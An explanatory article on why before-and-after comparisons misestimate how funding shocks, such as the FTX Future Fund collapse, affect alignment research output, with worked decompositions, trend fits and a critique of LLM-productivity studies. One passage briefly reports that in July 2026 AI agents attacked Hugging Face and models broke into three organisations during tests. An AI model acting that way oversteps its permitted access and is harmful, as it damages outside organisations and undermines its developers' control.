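# Confounds in before-and-after comparisons of alignment research output

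## What does a before-and-after comparison of research output measure?

Alignment research is the part of AI research that aims to make advanced AI systems act as people intend, without unintended harmful behaviour. This is roughly the definition in the UK government's February 2026 press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The work ranges from experiments on existing language models to proofs in complexity theory, and outsiders see it mostly through papers. Datasets usually count the wider class of safety papers, which includes any paper classified as AI safety under a stated rule.

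Philanthropic funds, governments and AI companies all pay for alignment research. The largest philanthropic funder by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from a grantmaking platform, puts Coefficient's 2025 giving at $409 million, against $60 million for Longview Philanthropy, $35 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $30 million for Macroscopic. These figures are best guesses, cover much more than alignment research, and count some money twice because funders give through one another. Governments run grant programmes such as the UK's Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million to which companies and philanthropies also contribute. AI companies employ their own alignment teams. OpenAI's *Advancing independent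 research on AI alignment* argues that some of this work needs frontier models and large amounts of computing power, which independent researchers often lack.

A funding shock is a large rise or fall, at a known date, in the money available for alignment research. The collapse of the FTX Future Fund in November 2022 was a downward shock. An upward shock is under way now. According to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

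People compare research output before and after a shock such as new funding to help explain why alignment research moves slowly. If output rises quickly after the funding arrives, a lack of resources may explain the slow progress. Otherwise, the cause may be the difficulty of doing the work or of checking it.

Geoffrey Irving, speaking as chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, supported the resource explanation when he called alignment "under-resourced" in a statement that DIGIT carried. But if output stayed flat after a funding announcement, that alone would not prove that the work is hard. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, argues that most of the money philanthropists hope to give is held up because very few people can find and vet projects. If that is right, output could stay flat because little of the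 money had reached researchers yet.

All of this takes for granted that the difference in output is the effect of the money. In general it isn't.

### What the difference contains

A before-and-after comparison is output after a date minus output before it, with no comparison group. People want to know the effect of the funding shock, which is output after the date minus what output would have been in the same period without the shock. Nobody observes this second quantity, called the counterfactual, so researchers have to estimate it.

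Statisticians write this down with potential outcomes, the results that would follow under each possible course of events. Suppose a grant arrives between two periods, and let Y₁ be output in the first period and Y₂ output in the second. A (1) after the symbol means the world in which the grant comes, and a (0) means the world in which no grant comes and nobody expects one. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022) use this notation in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* and stress that the number in brackets refers to the whole path of events, including what has not happened yet. So Y₁(1) and Y₁(0) can differ if people who expect a grant change what they do before the money arrives. Only one of the two worlds ever happens, which the statistician Paul Holland called the fundamental problem of causal inference.

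The effect of the money is Y₂(1) − Y₂(0). The comparison computes Y₂(1) − Y₁(1). Adding and subtracting the two unobserved quantities connects them:

Y₂(1) − Y₁(1) = [Y₂(1) − Y₂(0)] + [Y₂(0) − Y₁(0)] − [Y₁(1) − Y₁(0)]

In words:

observed difference = effect of the money + change that would have happened anyway − change already caused by anticipation

Suppose a field publishes 100 papers in the year before a large grant and 160 in the year after. If nobody had expected a grant, it would have published 95 in the first year and 150 in the second.

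| | Year before | Year after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grant comes (observed) | 100 | 160 |
| No grant, and none expected (never observed) | 95 | 150 |

The comparison gives a rise of 60, but the grant's effect is 10 (60 = 10 + 55 − 5). Crediting the grant with the whole rise would overstate its effect sixfold, almost entirely because the field was growing anyway.

The last term has a minus sign because anticipation changes the baseline. In the example, expecting the grant led people to produce five extra papers early, perhaps because a group hired ahead of the award, and the higher baseline made the difference smaller. Anticipation can also lower output, if researchers hold projects back until the money arrives or spend months writing proposals. If it had cut the first year's output to 90, the comparison would give 70, and the grant would look more effective because expecting it had reduced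 output the year before. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (Fenaroli, 2026) models the same effect in job training, where workers who learn that training is coming search less hard for work, so their earnings fall before the programme starts. It cites a study by Crépon and colleagues in which unemployed people left unemployment more slowly once they knew of upcoming training.

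With only the top row of the table to go on, no amount of care in subtracting recovers the 10. If the field would have stood still at 100, and nobody anticipated anything, the grant added 60 papers. If the field would have reached 180, the grant cost it 20. Both stories fit the data perfectly. Fenaroli proves that this problem survives even when there is an unfunded group to compare with. Her formula is

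ATT₁ = θ₁ + φ₀ − δ₁

where ATT₁ is the effect on the treated group, θ₁ is that group's change minus the comparison group's change, φ₀ is the anticipation effect, and δ₁ is the amount by which the two groups' trends would have differed anyway. Solved for θ₁, it has the same shape as the decomposition above, with δ₁ in place of the full 55. Without some limit on φ₀ and δ₁, the effect could be any number at all. A before-and-after comparison starts from a worse position, since nothing has been subtracted from the 55.

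*No grant* in the bottom row could mean that the funder never decided to give one, or that it decided to and then did not pay. The toy example uses the first meaning, with no grant and none expected. *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies* (2025) separates the decision to adopt a policy from its implementation, and suggests that researchers may have the decision in mind while writing down assumptions about the implementation. Suppose that a grant which people expected but never received would have left the second year at 152 papers. Under the second meaning, the first year is 100 whether or not the funder pays, so the anticipation term drops out and 60 = 8 + 52. The grant's effect is therefore 10 papers under the first meaning and 8 under the second, and neither is a mistake. The gap could be much wider for a fund that collapses, because a world in which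 it had kept paying is very different from one in which it had never existed.

So far the papers have counted themselves. In practice somebody assembles a dataset, and

counted output = true output × the share that the dataset captures

If a dataset captures the same share of papers in both years, the comparison understates the increase but gives the correct growth rate. When true output rises from 100 papers to 160, a dataset that captures 80% of them would show 80 and then 128, a rise of 48, which is still 60% growth. If the share changes, the growth rate is wrong too. If coverage rose from 80% to 90% between the two years, the counts would be 80 and 144, which is 80% growth. Of the 64 additional papers, ten come from the wider coverage alone and nine from the grant's own ten papers. Even if true output had stayed at 100, the same improvement in coverage would have added ten papers to the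 count just after the grant money arrived.

### History, maturation and instrumentation

Campbell and Stanley (1963) described these problems for education researchers in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*. They wrote the before-and-after design as O₁ X O₂, where O₁ and O₂ are observations of the same group before and after a treatment, X. They introduced it as a "bad example" and used it to illustrate several rival explanations for a difference between O₁ and O₂. Three of these explanations apply to research output almost unchanged.

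In a before-and-after comparison, "history" means specific events, other than the treatment, that occur between the two measurements. In a 1940 classroom study, students read Nazi propaganda so that the investigator could see whether it changed their attitudes. France fell while they were reading it, which could also have changed their attitudes. In alignment research, a new language model released in the same months as a grant gives everyone in the field something new to study, whether or not the grant funds them.

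Maturation covers changes that happen as time passes, such as students growing older, hungrier or more tired. The textbook chapter *Quasi-Experimental Research* cites a review by Michael Posternak and Ivan Miller in which people on waiting lists for depression treatment improved by 10 to 15% on average before receiving any. In alignment research, students who entered the field some years ago finish their doctorates and begin to publish, with or without a grant.

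The 55 includes the effects of both history and maturation, which need different corrections. Maturation is a steady process that also affects earlier years, so a trend line fitted to those years can partly account for it. The trend line can't account for history when it takes the form of an abrupt event, because such an event has no effect on earlier years.

Instrumentation means a change in the measuring device or in the people using it. If teachers grade one set of essays before a course and another after it, their standards may drift in between. Campbell and Stanley suggest shuffling the two sets together and grading them without knowing which came first. The equivalent threat in alignment research is a change in the classification rule, the sources searched or the words authors use for their own work, which is the moving share from the example above. Applying one fixed rule to the papers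 from both periods at once deals with a drifting classifier, much as shuffling deals with drifting grading standards. It doesn't help if authors have started to describe the same kind of work as safety, because then the text being classified has changed.

Funding records change in the same way. Manifund, which tracks the main funders' public grant lists, found that the 2025 total for one Coefficient Giving fund fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million within two weeks, apparently because the funder re-dated or reclassified some grants. The Long-Term Future Fund's recorded total for 2026 rose from $0.3 million to $0.69 million over a similar period, as seven back-dated grants appeared. An analyst can therefore misjudge the size of a funding shock as well as its effect.

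Campbell and Stanley accept the design when the experimenter can shut out other influences, as in much laboratory physics. They also consider history, meaning outside events between the two measurements, a minor concern when the measurements are an hour or two apart. A research field can't be isolated this way, and papers take months or years to appear, so the measurements have to be far apart.

Regression to the mean can also distort the comparison, because funders do not choose their moment at random. A group selected for an extreme score will tend to score closer to the average next time, even without any intervention. In one worked example, with a mean of 10 and a correlation of 0.5 between two tests, pupils who scored 7 on the first test average 8.5 on the second. A funder who steps in after an unusually thin year for papers will probably see a recovery, much of which would have happened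 anyway. Labour economists call a similar pattern Ashenfelter's dip, after the finding that future participants in job training saw their earnings decline just before they enrolled. Fenaroli notes that such a dip may reflect anticipation, a trend that already differed, or both. A fall in papers just before a grant would be just as ambiguous, since it might be the bad year that prompted the grant or the result of researchers waiting for the money.

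### Grantees, the field and progress

So far, Y has meant the output of a field. It could also mean the output of the grant recipients or progress on the alignment problem, and the same grant can affect each very differently.

The effect on grantees is how much more the funded researchers produced than they would have without funding. Econometric studies usually try to estimate this type of quantity, which Roth and colleagues call the average treatment effect on the treated. When OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, it said the gift would let the fund support more already-vetted projects. This is a plausible claim about grantees, but it doesn't establish how many of those projects would have found other money or gone ahead on a smaller scale.

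The effect on the whole field's output can be larger or smaller than the grantees' gain. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to consider bigger budgets, including higher salaries to compete for top talent. Hiring someone who was working on advertising adds a researcher to the field, but hiring someone who was already doing alignment research elsewhere mostly moves one. If grantees publish 16 more papers because of a grant, while the groups that lost staff to them publish 6 fewer, the field gains 10 papers. Spillovers can also be positive, as when a funded group releases a tool that unfunded groups then use. Roth and colleagues point out that the standard potential-outcome notation rules out both kinds of spillover, because it lets each unit's outcome depend only on that unit's own treatment.

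Funders say they want progress. Coefficient Giving writes that its goal "isn't to move money" but to make headway on the most important and neglected problems, and The Alignment Project describes its grants as a way of accelerating progress. The number of papers is a rough proxy for progress. A grant spent on computing power may allow much larger experiments without increasing the number of papers. One good result can make a dozen planned papers unnecessary. A company can learn something important and never publish it, and a well-funded group can publish thirty papers that nobody builds on. The decomposition would also hold with progress as Y, but there is no agreed unit of progress to use in the table.

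The debate over whether scarce resources or hard problems hold back alignment research is about progress. Even if someone isolated the 10 papers and showed that the grant caused them, they might all be on questions that were already easy to make progress on, with no progress on the hard ones.

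## How much would the field have grown without the funding change?

In the toy example, growth that would have happened anyway made up 55 of the 60 extra papers. For a real funding shock, analysts usually estimate this growth by extending the trend from earlier years. The collapse of the FTX Future Fund is a fair test of the method because the loss was sudden and has an exact date. The money disappeared because a cryptocurrency exchange failed, so no funder chose the timing in response to a good or bad year for papers, and regression to the mean is less of a concern than usual.

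### What the collapse took away

The FTX Future Fund was part of the FTX exchange's charitable foundation, and most of its money came from FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. It launched in February 2022, took open applications only until 21 March, and then wrote that it had no plans to resume them. But by June it had put $132 million into 262 grants and investments, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report.

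FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The Future Fund's staff resigned as the exchange failed, and Fortune (2022) quoted their open letter, in which they warned of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". Four days after the filing, Kahn (2022), in *Why Sam Bankman-Fried’s FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research*, called the collapse the biggest AI story of the week.

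Only a fraction of the fund's money had gone to AI safety. Its grants database implies that AI safety received about $20 million up to June and about $32 million up to August. The longer count excludes later donations because many recipients had to return them in the bankruptcy. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a news item based on New York Times reporting, gives a similar figure, $30 million. Its examples include $1.25 million for the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and $1.5 million for Cornell University.

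According to the same item, FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations, but $500 million of that was an investment in Anthropic. Anthropic develops and sells the Claude models, and alignment research is only part of its work. The investment also bought shares, which still have an owner after the investor goes bankrupt. An analyst who took $530 million as the size of the shock would overstate the grants by a factor of about 17 and understate the effect per dollar by the same factor.

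Even $32 million includes only what the fund had given by August, and nobody knows how much more it would have given if it hadn't collapsed. The fund aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. About 15% of its spending to June went to AI safety ($20 million of $132 million). If that share had held, AI safety would have received between $15 million and $150 million a year.

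Some of the money already paid out was also hard to use. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) describes researchers trying to return grants before a court could order them to, and a Cambridge student who had dropped out after a grant fell through. In *Hard Numbers*, Nover reported that FTX's new managers were exploring whether they could reclaim $6.5 million from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit. A group still holding FTX money in 2023 could reasonably have decided not to spend it.

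### Output rose after the money disappeared

The longest consistent series of safety papers covers ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three large machine-learning conferences, and applies one classification rule to every accepted paper.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.33% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.71% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.66% |
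| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 0.96% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.53% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.15% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.07% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.34% |

The 2026 row covers ICLR and ICML only, yet it already exceeds the 2025 total for all three conferences.

The number of papers rose from 48 in 2022 to 101 in 2023 and 370 in 2024. If a before-and-after comparison measured the effect of the funding change, this rise would mean that losing one of its largest funders greatly helped the field, which hardly anyone would believe. If FTX had stayed solvent and the fund had kept making grants, the counts might have been much the same, and the rise in the two years after a major new funder arrived would have seemed like excellent evidence that its grants worked. The comparison is equally flawed in both cases, although its result is more believable in the second.

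### Choosing a trend

The obvious correction is to measure how far output rose above its existing trend. The count rose from 9 papers in 2019 to 48 in 2022, or (48/9)^(1/3) − 1 = 75% a year. Two more years at that rate would have brought 84 papers in 2023 and 147 in 2024. If the trend is measured from 2020 instead, when the count was 26, growth is (48/26)^(1/2) − 1 = 36% a year, and the predictions are 65 and 89.

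Either starting year is defensible. Starting in 2019 uses all the data, but the prediction then depends heavily on that year's count of only nine papers. If the count had been 12, the prediction for 2024 would fall from 147 to 121. Starting in 2020 avoids the small base but leaves only two annual growth rates to average, 19% and 55%.

Other choices are also defensible. A straight line assumes that the field adds a fixed number of papers each year (about 12, fitted to 2019–22) and gives lower predictions than steady percentage growth. An analyst might also leave out 2022 because the Future Fund was already giving out money for most of that year. The observed counts were 101 in 2023 and 370 in 2024.

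| Trend extended | Predicted 2023 | "Effect" in 2023 | Predicted 2024 | "Effect" in 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth rate of 2019–22 | 84 | +17 | 147 | +223 |
| Growth rate of 2020–22 | 65 | +36 | 89 | +281 |
| Growth rate of 2019–21 | 107 | −6 | 198 | +172 |
| Straight line, 2019–22 | 59 | +42 | 71 | +299 |

For 2023, even the sign of the estimated effect depends on the choice of trend. Three of the trends imply that the fund's collapse added papers, and the one that leaves out 2022 implies that it reduced output by six. Awkwardly, that last trend also implies that the fund's launch reduced output by ten papers the year before, since it predicts 58 papers for 2022 and 48 appeared.

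The 2024 total of 370 papers is far above what any of the four trends predicted, so it seems safe to conclude that output accelerated. But funding fell, so something else must have caused the acceleration, and its effect could easily hide a loss of 10 or 50 papers.

Headcount is another possible baseline. Rough estimates put the number of full-time technical AI safety researchers at about 300 in 2022 and 600 in 2025, which is growth of 26% a year. With constant output per person, that would give about 60 papers in 2023 and 76 in 2024. But losing the fund may have reduced hiring after 2022. If so, a baseline built on actual headcount already includes part of the damage, and subtracting it would understate the damage.

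Extending the 2019–2022 trend predicts how the field would have grown if the Future Fund had never existed, because the fund did not exist from 2019 to 2021 and had only a few months in 2022 to influence published papers. After November 2022 the fund was gone, so the comparison is between a field that never had the fund and one that had it briefly and lost it. With perfect data, this comparison would measure the combined effect of the disruption (the student who dropped out, the grants that people paid back) and whatever the $32 million had bought. It would not measure the loss of future grants, which is what most people mean by the effect of the collapse. Measuring that loss would require the trend of a field in which the fund kept making grants, and no such trend exists.

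### What four yearly points can support

The formal version of this exercise is an interrupted time series. Analysts fit a line to the years before an event and let both its level and its slope change afterwards. For a field that grows by percentages, the usual model works with logarithms:

log Yₜ = a + b·t + c·Dₜ + d·(t − 2023)·Dₜ + eₜ

Here Yₜ is the number of papers in year t, and Dₜ is 0 through 2022 and 1 from 2023 on. The trend before 2023 is a + b·t. The jump in 2023 is c, the change in the growth rate after that is d, and eₜ is the difference between the actual count and the fitted line in year t. A funder would hope to estimate the effect of the money from c and d.

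Fitting a line to all the counts from 2019 to 2022 has an advantage over joining two of them, because the scatter around the line shows how far a forecast could miss. A least-squares line through the logarithms of these counts gives growth of 68% a year and predicts 89 papers in 2023 and 150 in 2024. The scatter is large, and the 95% prediction intervals run from 13 to 621 papers for 2023 and from 14 to about 1,590 for 2024.

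The observed counts of 101 and 370 lie well inside those ranges. On this evidence, the collapse might have added 88 papers in 2023 or prevented 520. It could have halved or doubled output without producing a significant change in an interrupted time series. Even the 2024 acceleration, which looks dramatic in the table, doesn't stand out statistically because the four early years are so erratic.

The intervals are wide mostly because fitting a line to four points leaves only two degrees of freedom. A 95% interval therefore extends 4.3 standard errors on either side of the estimate, compared with about 2 in a long series. The calculation also assumes that each year's error is independent of the last one and roughly normal on the log scale, and four points are too few to test either assumption. If good years tend to follow good years, which seems likely in a field where students take several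 years to train, the intervals are probably still too narrow.

The years after the collapse also provide too few data points. A jump and a change in slope can fit any two points exactly, so the 2023 and 2024 counts alone can't test the fit. The 2025 count adds one point to check it against. The 2026 count can't be added without adjustment because it is missing a conference.

A monthly count of preprints from 2019 to 2022 would provide 48 early data points and a much better estimate of the trend, but it wouldn't separate the effect of FTX's collapse from the effects of other events at the same time. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. In monthly data, a variable that switches on with the collapse would be almost identical to one that switches on with ChatGPT, so a regression could not separate their effects however many months it covered.

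### Bigger conferences and a bigger share

Part of the growth has nothing to do with AI safety. The number of safety papers is the number of accepted papers multiplied by safety's share of them, so the rise from 2022 to 2024 splits into two factors:

370/48 = (8,905/4,998) × (4.15%/0.96%)

7.7 ≈ 1.8 × 4.3

From 2022 to 2024, the number of papers accepted by the conferences grew 1.8-fold, and safety's share of them grew 4.3-fold. Grants of $32 million for AI safety can't plausibly have caused the growth in total papers, which reflects the expansion of machine learning as a whole. If safety's share had stayed at its 2022 level, that growth would have raised the number of safety papers from 48 to 86, close to the 89 predicted from the 2020–22 trend.

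The conferences also grew faster, by 33% a year from 2022 to 2024 compared with 23% a year from 2019 to 2022. To allow for this, an analyst can extend the trend in alignment's share of accepted papers and multiply it by the actual number of accepted papers. This raises the prediction for 2024 from 147 to 173 if the trend starts in 2019, and from 89 to 116 if it starts in 2020. The observed count was 370, so gaps of 197 and 254 remain. Conference growth therefore explains only a small part of the acceleration. Most of it came from the change in share, and most of that change happened in a single year, from 1.5% in 2023 to 4.2% in 2024.

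Measuring safety papers as a share of all conference papers removes one confounder, the growth of the conferences. But the share can fall even when the amount of safety research doesn't. Between 2020 and 2021, the number of safety papers rose from 26 to 31, while their share fell from 0.71% to 0.66% because other topics grew faster. Reporting both the number and the share seems sensible.

Isolating the share of safety papers also doesn't show why it rose. Many of the new safety papers came from authors with no visible tie to a safety organisation, and researchers throughout machine learning now had chatbots to test. Funding may also have contributed, since a lot of it arrived in the same two years.

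### Replacement money and new money

At least five other funding changes followed the collapse within about fourteen months, and the trend calculations do not account for them.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, acted first. It invited applications from people whose Future Fund grants had never arrived and from people who had received the money but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors. It did not promise to replace the grants in full. It planned to judge applications by the same standard as its other programmes, and it expected that standard to rise. It warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction, though it would give some weight to stability and continuity.

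The total that reached former Future Fund grantees is hard to establish because Open Philanthropy lists $753,162 for individuals' career transitions but records its grants to organisations on other pages. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, was also cutting back at the time, though this shock was smaller than the collapse of FTX and partly unrelated to it. It paused most new commitments in these areas for about a month while it worked out its new standard, and its available capital had fallen over the previous year, partly because the price of Meta shares had dropped.

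New programmes soon followed. On 27 February 2023, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) posted a call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, which offered $20 million over two years in grants of up to $1.5 million. Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of that total, so adding the two funders' budgets together counts the $5 million twice. The deadlines were 26 May 2023 and 16 January 2024, and projects could run for three or four years. NSF announced $10.9 million of awards to eleven projects, including one at Harvard on the theory of generative AI safety, but several others dealt with self-driving vehicles, robots or power systems. These are safety research by the programme's definition, but it is much less certain that their papers would count as safety papers in the conference series.

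The largest headline figure came from the UK government, whose *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt* announced the Foundation Model Taskforce on 24 April 2023. The taskforce later became the AI Security Institute. The announcement mentions safety throughout, but it also gives the aims as "sovereign" national capability and broad adoption, and earmarks the funding for model infrastructure and public service procurement. Counting the full £100 million as alignment funding would repeat the mistake of counting FTX's stake in Anthropic.

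Companies then entered with smaller sums aimed more directly at research. On 25 October 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft jointly announced a $10 million AI Safety Fund in OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates*. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that now runs the fund, says on its *AI Safety Fund* page that the first round of research grants began in April 2024. In December 2023, OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a partnership with former Google head Eric Schmidt, offered another $10 million for work on aligning AI systems more capable than humans. Grants ran from $100,000 to $2 million. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI was especially keen to attract newcomers.

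The NSF programme and the two company funds add up to $40 million, which is more than the Future Fund had given to AI safety by August 2022. But they didn't replace the Future Fund's money dollar for dollar, because NSF was funding multi-year projects and the AI Safety Fund made no grants until about seventeen months after the collapse. Public grant records suggest these three programmes supplied about $23 million of the roughly $111 million that went to AI safety in 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also raised its giving from about $18 million in 2022 to at least $30 million in 2023.

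It is unclear how long funding stayed below its 2022 level. A mid-2023 projection estimated that the main philanthropic funders would give about 30% less to AI safety that year than in 2022, but it probably underestimated Open Philanthropy's giving. Funding may have recovered by 2024, in which case comparing 2022 with 2024 would not measure the effect of reduced funding.

These programmes distort the comparison in different ways. Open Philanthropy made its emergency grants because of the collapse, so they are part of its effect. The company funds and the UK taskforce appeared in a year when chatbots had made AI safety a public issue, and they would probably have appeared even if FTX had survived. The NSF programme is harder to classify because its partner was reacting to the collapse, but a federal call for proposals that came out three and a half months later was probably in preparation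 beforehand.

The estimated effect of losing a funder depends on whether it includes the replacement funding that the loss prompted. Suppose a field publishes 100 papers a year, 20 of them thanks to a fund that then collapses. Emergency grants rescue 12 of the 20, and unrelated new programmes add 15, so output rises to 107 the next year. The collapse itself reduced output by 8 papers, since the emergency grants would not have existed without it, while the lost grants had been producing 20. The 8 measures how well the field withstood the loss, and the 20 is the figure needed to estimate how many papers a grant produces. To get either figure from the 107, an analyst would have to know how many papers each of the other programmes produced, and those effects of funding are just as hard to estimate as the original one.

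Current grants have a similar overlap with outside events. In July 2026 OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. Both companies then paused some of their training. Coefficient Giving made its large August commitments amid these events. Researchers will write about the incidents for years, so any comparison of 2025 with 2027 will include papers that would have been written without the grants.

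## How do new language models change output at the same time?

A new language model can raise alignment research output in two ways. It gives researchers something to write about, as the security incidents of July 2026 did, and it can also do part of their work by writing code, analysing results and drafting text. The two are worth separating because they affect different researchers by very different amounts.

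### Models as objects of study

Much alignment research consists of experiments on particular models, so each release changes which experiments are possible. If a company offers a model only through a website or a paid interface, outsiders can still test whether it misleads users or helps with dangerous requests by prompting it. If the company publishes the weights, which are the numbers that training produces, outsiders can also retrain the model and examine its internal computations. Neither kind of work strictly needs a grant, though experiments on large open-weight models need expensive hardware.

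The release of a language model probably affects alignment research more than most fields, because it gives alignment researchers something new to study. The evidence from computer science as a whole is mixed. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, analysed 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. The number of computer science papers appeared to grow faster after 2022, which they associate with language models, but the field's topics showed no similar shift. Computer science papers had been becoming more alike since 2015, as researchers concentrated on deep learning and generative AI, and if anything this trend slowed slightly from 2021.

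In Campbell and Stanley's terms, that looks more like maturation than history. I would not carry the finding over to AI safety, though.

Safety papers' share of papers at the three large conferences nearly tripled in 2024, but they are such a tiny part of computer science that an average over 440,000 papers in the field could easily not show the increase.

Counting the papers that study new models would overstate how much those models increase output, because many of the researchers would otherwise have studied an older model. If 60 papers test a newly released model, and researchers would have written 45 of them about its predecessor instead, the release added 15 papers.

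Model releases are also so frequent that almost any funding date has one nearby. Meta announced the language model LLaMA, whose weights it shared with researchers, on 24 February 2023, three days before the US National Science Foundation posted its $20 million call for safety proposals. The most difficult case is still ChatGPT, which appeared 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy.

### Nineteen days

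Yearly counts show only the combined effect of the two events, and even monthly counts can't separate them, as the previous section explained. Output in 2023 was 17 papers above the prediction from one of the earlier trends. That could mean that the collapse had no effect and ChatGPT added 17 papers, or that the collapse prevented 40 papers and ChatGPT added 57.

The speed of a change in output also doesn't show whether language models or lost grants caused it. In *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues estimated that a language model had substantially modified 2.4% of sentences in computer science abstracts in November 2022, which is about the method's error rate, and 22.5% by September 2024. Researchers took up the tool over nearly two years, and the effects of lost grants would also have built up over a year or two, as projects ended early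 and people left.

Comparing dates can't separate the two effects, so the remaining option is to compare researchers who used chatbots with those who didn't. The difference between the groups might show how much chatbots affect output as tools.

### Researchers who used the tools

The best-known attempt is *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, which Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025. They collected 2.1 million preprints, papers that authors post online before peer review, from January 2018 to June 2024. The preprints came from three servers: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities).

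To detect AI-assisted writing, the researchers compared the words in abstracts from before 2023 with the words in GPT-3.5's rewrites of them. They counted an author as an adopter from the month of the author's first abstract that sufficiently resembled the rewrites. They then compared each adopter's monthly output before and after that date with the output of similar authors whom the detector never flagged.

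Adopting language models was associated with 36.2% more preprints on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN. The gains were largest for researchers who probably write in a second language. They reached 89.3% on bioRxiv for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, while researchers on arXiv with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries gained 23.7%. This suggests that much of the benefit came from help with writing.

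Kusumegi and colleagues sensibly left out the core AI subfields so that growing interest in AI would not look like higher productivity. But the excluded categories include machine learning, artificial intelligence and computational linguistics, which probably contain most alignment papers. Applying the 36.2% estimate to alignment research therefore assumes that alignment researchers respond to language models as physicists and mathematicians do.

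They also say that they do not identify a causal effect. Researchers choose whether and when to adopt language models, and those who publish more seem to use the tools more. Liang and colleagues estimated that models had modified 22.9% of sentences in abstracts by computer scientists with three or more first-authored preprints in the previous year, compared with 20.0% for the rest. Comparing authors with their own past removes constant differences like this one, but not changes over time, such as a new job that leads someone to write more and try new software in the same month.

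### How the dating rule creates growth

In *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) found a more basic problem that would arise even if language models had no effect on anybody and the detector flagged papers at random.

Let p be the chance that the detector flags any one paper. In a month when an author posts n papers, the chance of at least one flag is

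1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each paper has a 30% chance of being flagged, the chance that at least one is flagged in a given month is 30% for an author with one paper, 66% with three and 83% with five. An author's first flag is therefore likely to come in an unusually busy month. The published chart left out the adoption month. When Renault and colleagues reran the regression with it included, they found a sharp surge in output in that month.

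The month before the first flag distorts the results more, because the analysis compares every other month with it. It can't contain a flagged paper, since the first month with one counts as the adoption month. Months with many papers usually include a flagged one, so months without one tend to have few papers.

The size of the resulting error is easy to work out if papers arrive independently at a steady average rate of μ a month, which makes the monthly count follow a Poisson distribution. Random flagging then splits an author's papers into two independent streams, a flagged one averaging μp papers a month and an unflagged one averaging μ(1 − p). A month without flags contains only the second stream, so it averages μ(1 − p) papers. Nothing restricts the months after the first flag, and they average μ again. The event study reports the logarithm of the ratio between the two:

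log[μ / (μ(1 − p))] = −log(1 − p)

The author's productivity cancels out, and only the flag rate matters. For p = 0.3, the spurious effect is −log 0.7 = 0.36, which reads as a rise of 43%. An author who posts one paper a month on average, before and after, would produce this record:

| Month | Average number of papers |
| --- | --- |
| Month before the first flag | 0.70 |
| Month of the first flag | 1.86 |
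| Any later month | 1.00 |

A better detector wouldn't solve the problem. Even if it flagged exactly the papers that used a language model, p would equal the true rate of use, but the month before the first flag would still have few papers.

Renault and colleagues checked the argument by simulating 100,000 authors whose underlying productivity never changed, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. When they dated adoption by the first flag, a standard test at the 5% level showed a positive effect in 99.8% of the runs. When they assigned the dates at random, the test showed one in 4.9% of the runs, about the rate expected when there is no effect.

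They then rebuilt the study from arXiv records and ran three placebo tests, which repeat the analysis with flags that carry no information about language models. The first test flagged papers at random, and the second flagged any abstract containing "data", "paper" or "find". The third used the real detector but moved the whole analysis to January 2020–June 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

| What triggered "adoption" | Average effect afterwards (log scale) |
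| --- | --- |
| AI detector, replication of the original study | 0.36 |
| Ordinary words | 0.37 |
| Random flags | 0.30 |
| AI detector, before ChatGPT | 0.11 |

By this measure, writing the word "data" appeared to raise productivity as much as using a language model did. The pre-ChatGPT effect is smaller because the detector flagged fewer papers in that period, so p was lower.

The 0.30 for random flags is the average of 0.16, 0.31 and 0.44, the effects for p = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The Poisson formula gives smaller effects of 0.11, 0.22 and 0.36. Real authors probably post papers in bursts, which would leave even fewer papers in the flag-free months than under the formula. But the gap could also come from a real effect of language models that got into the placebo.

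Renault and colleagues claim only that a pattern is not distinctive evidence of an effect if it also appears without one. They do not claim that language models leave productivity unchanged, and they do not say how much of the original estimate is spurious. *PNAS* has since published the critique, according to RITM, Renault's research centre at Université Paris-Saclay.

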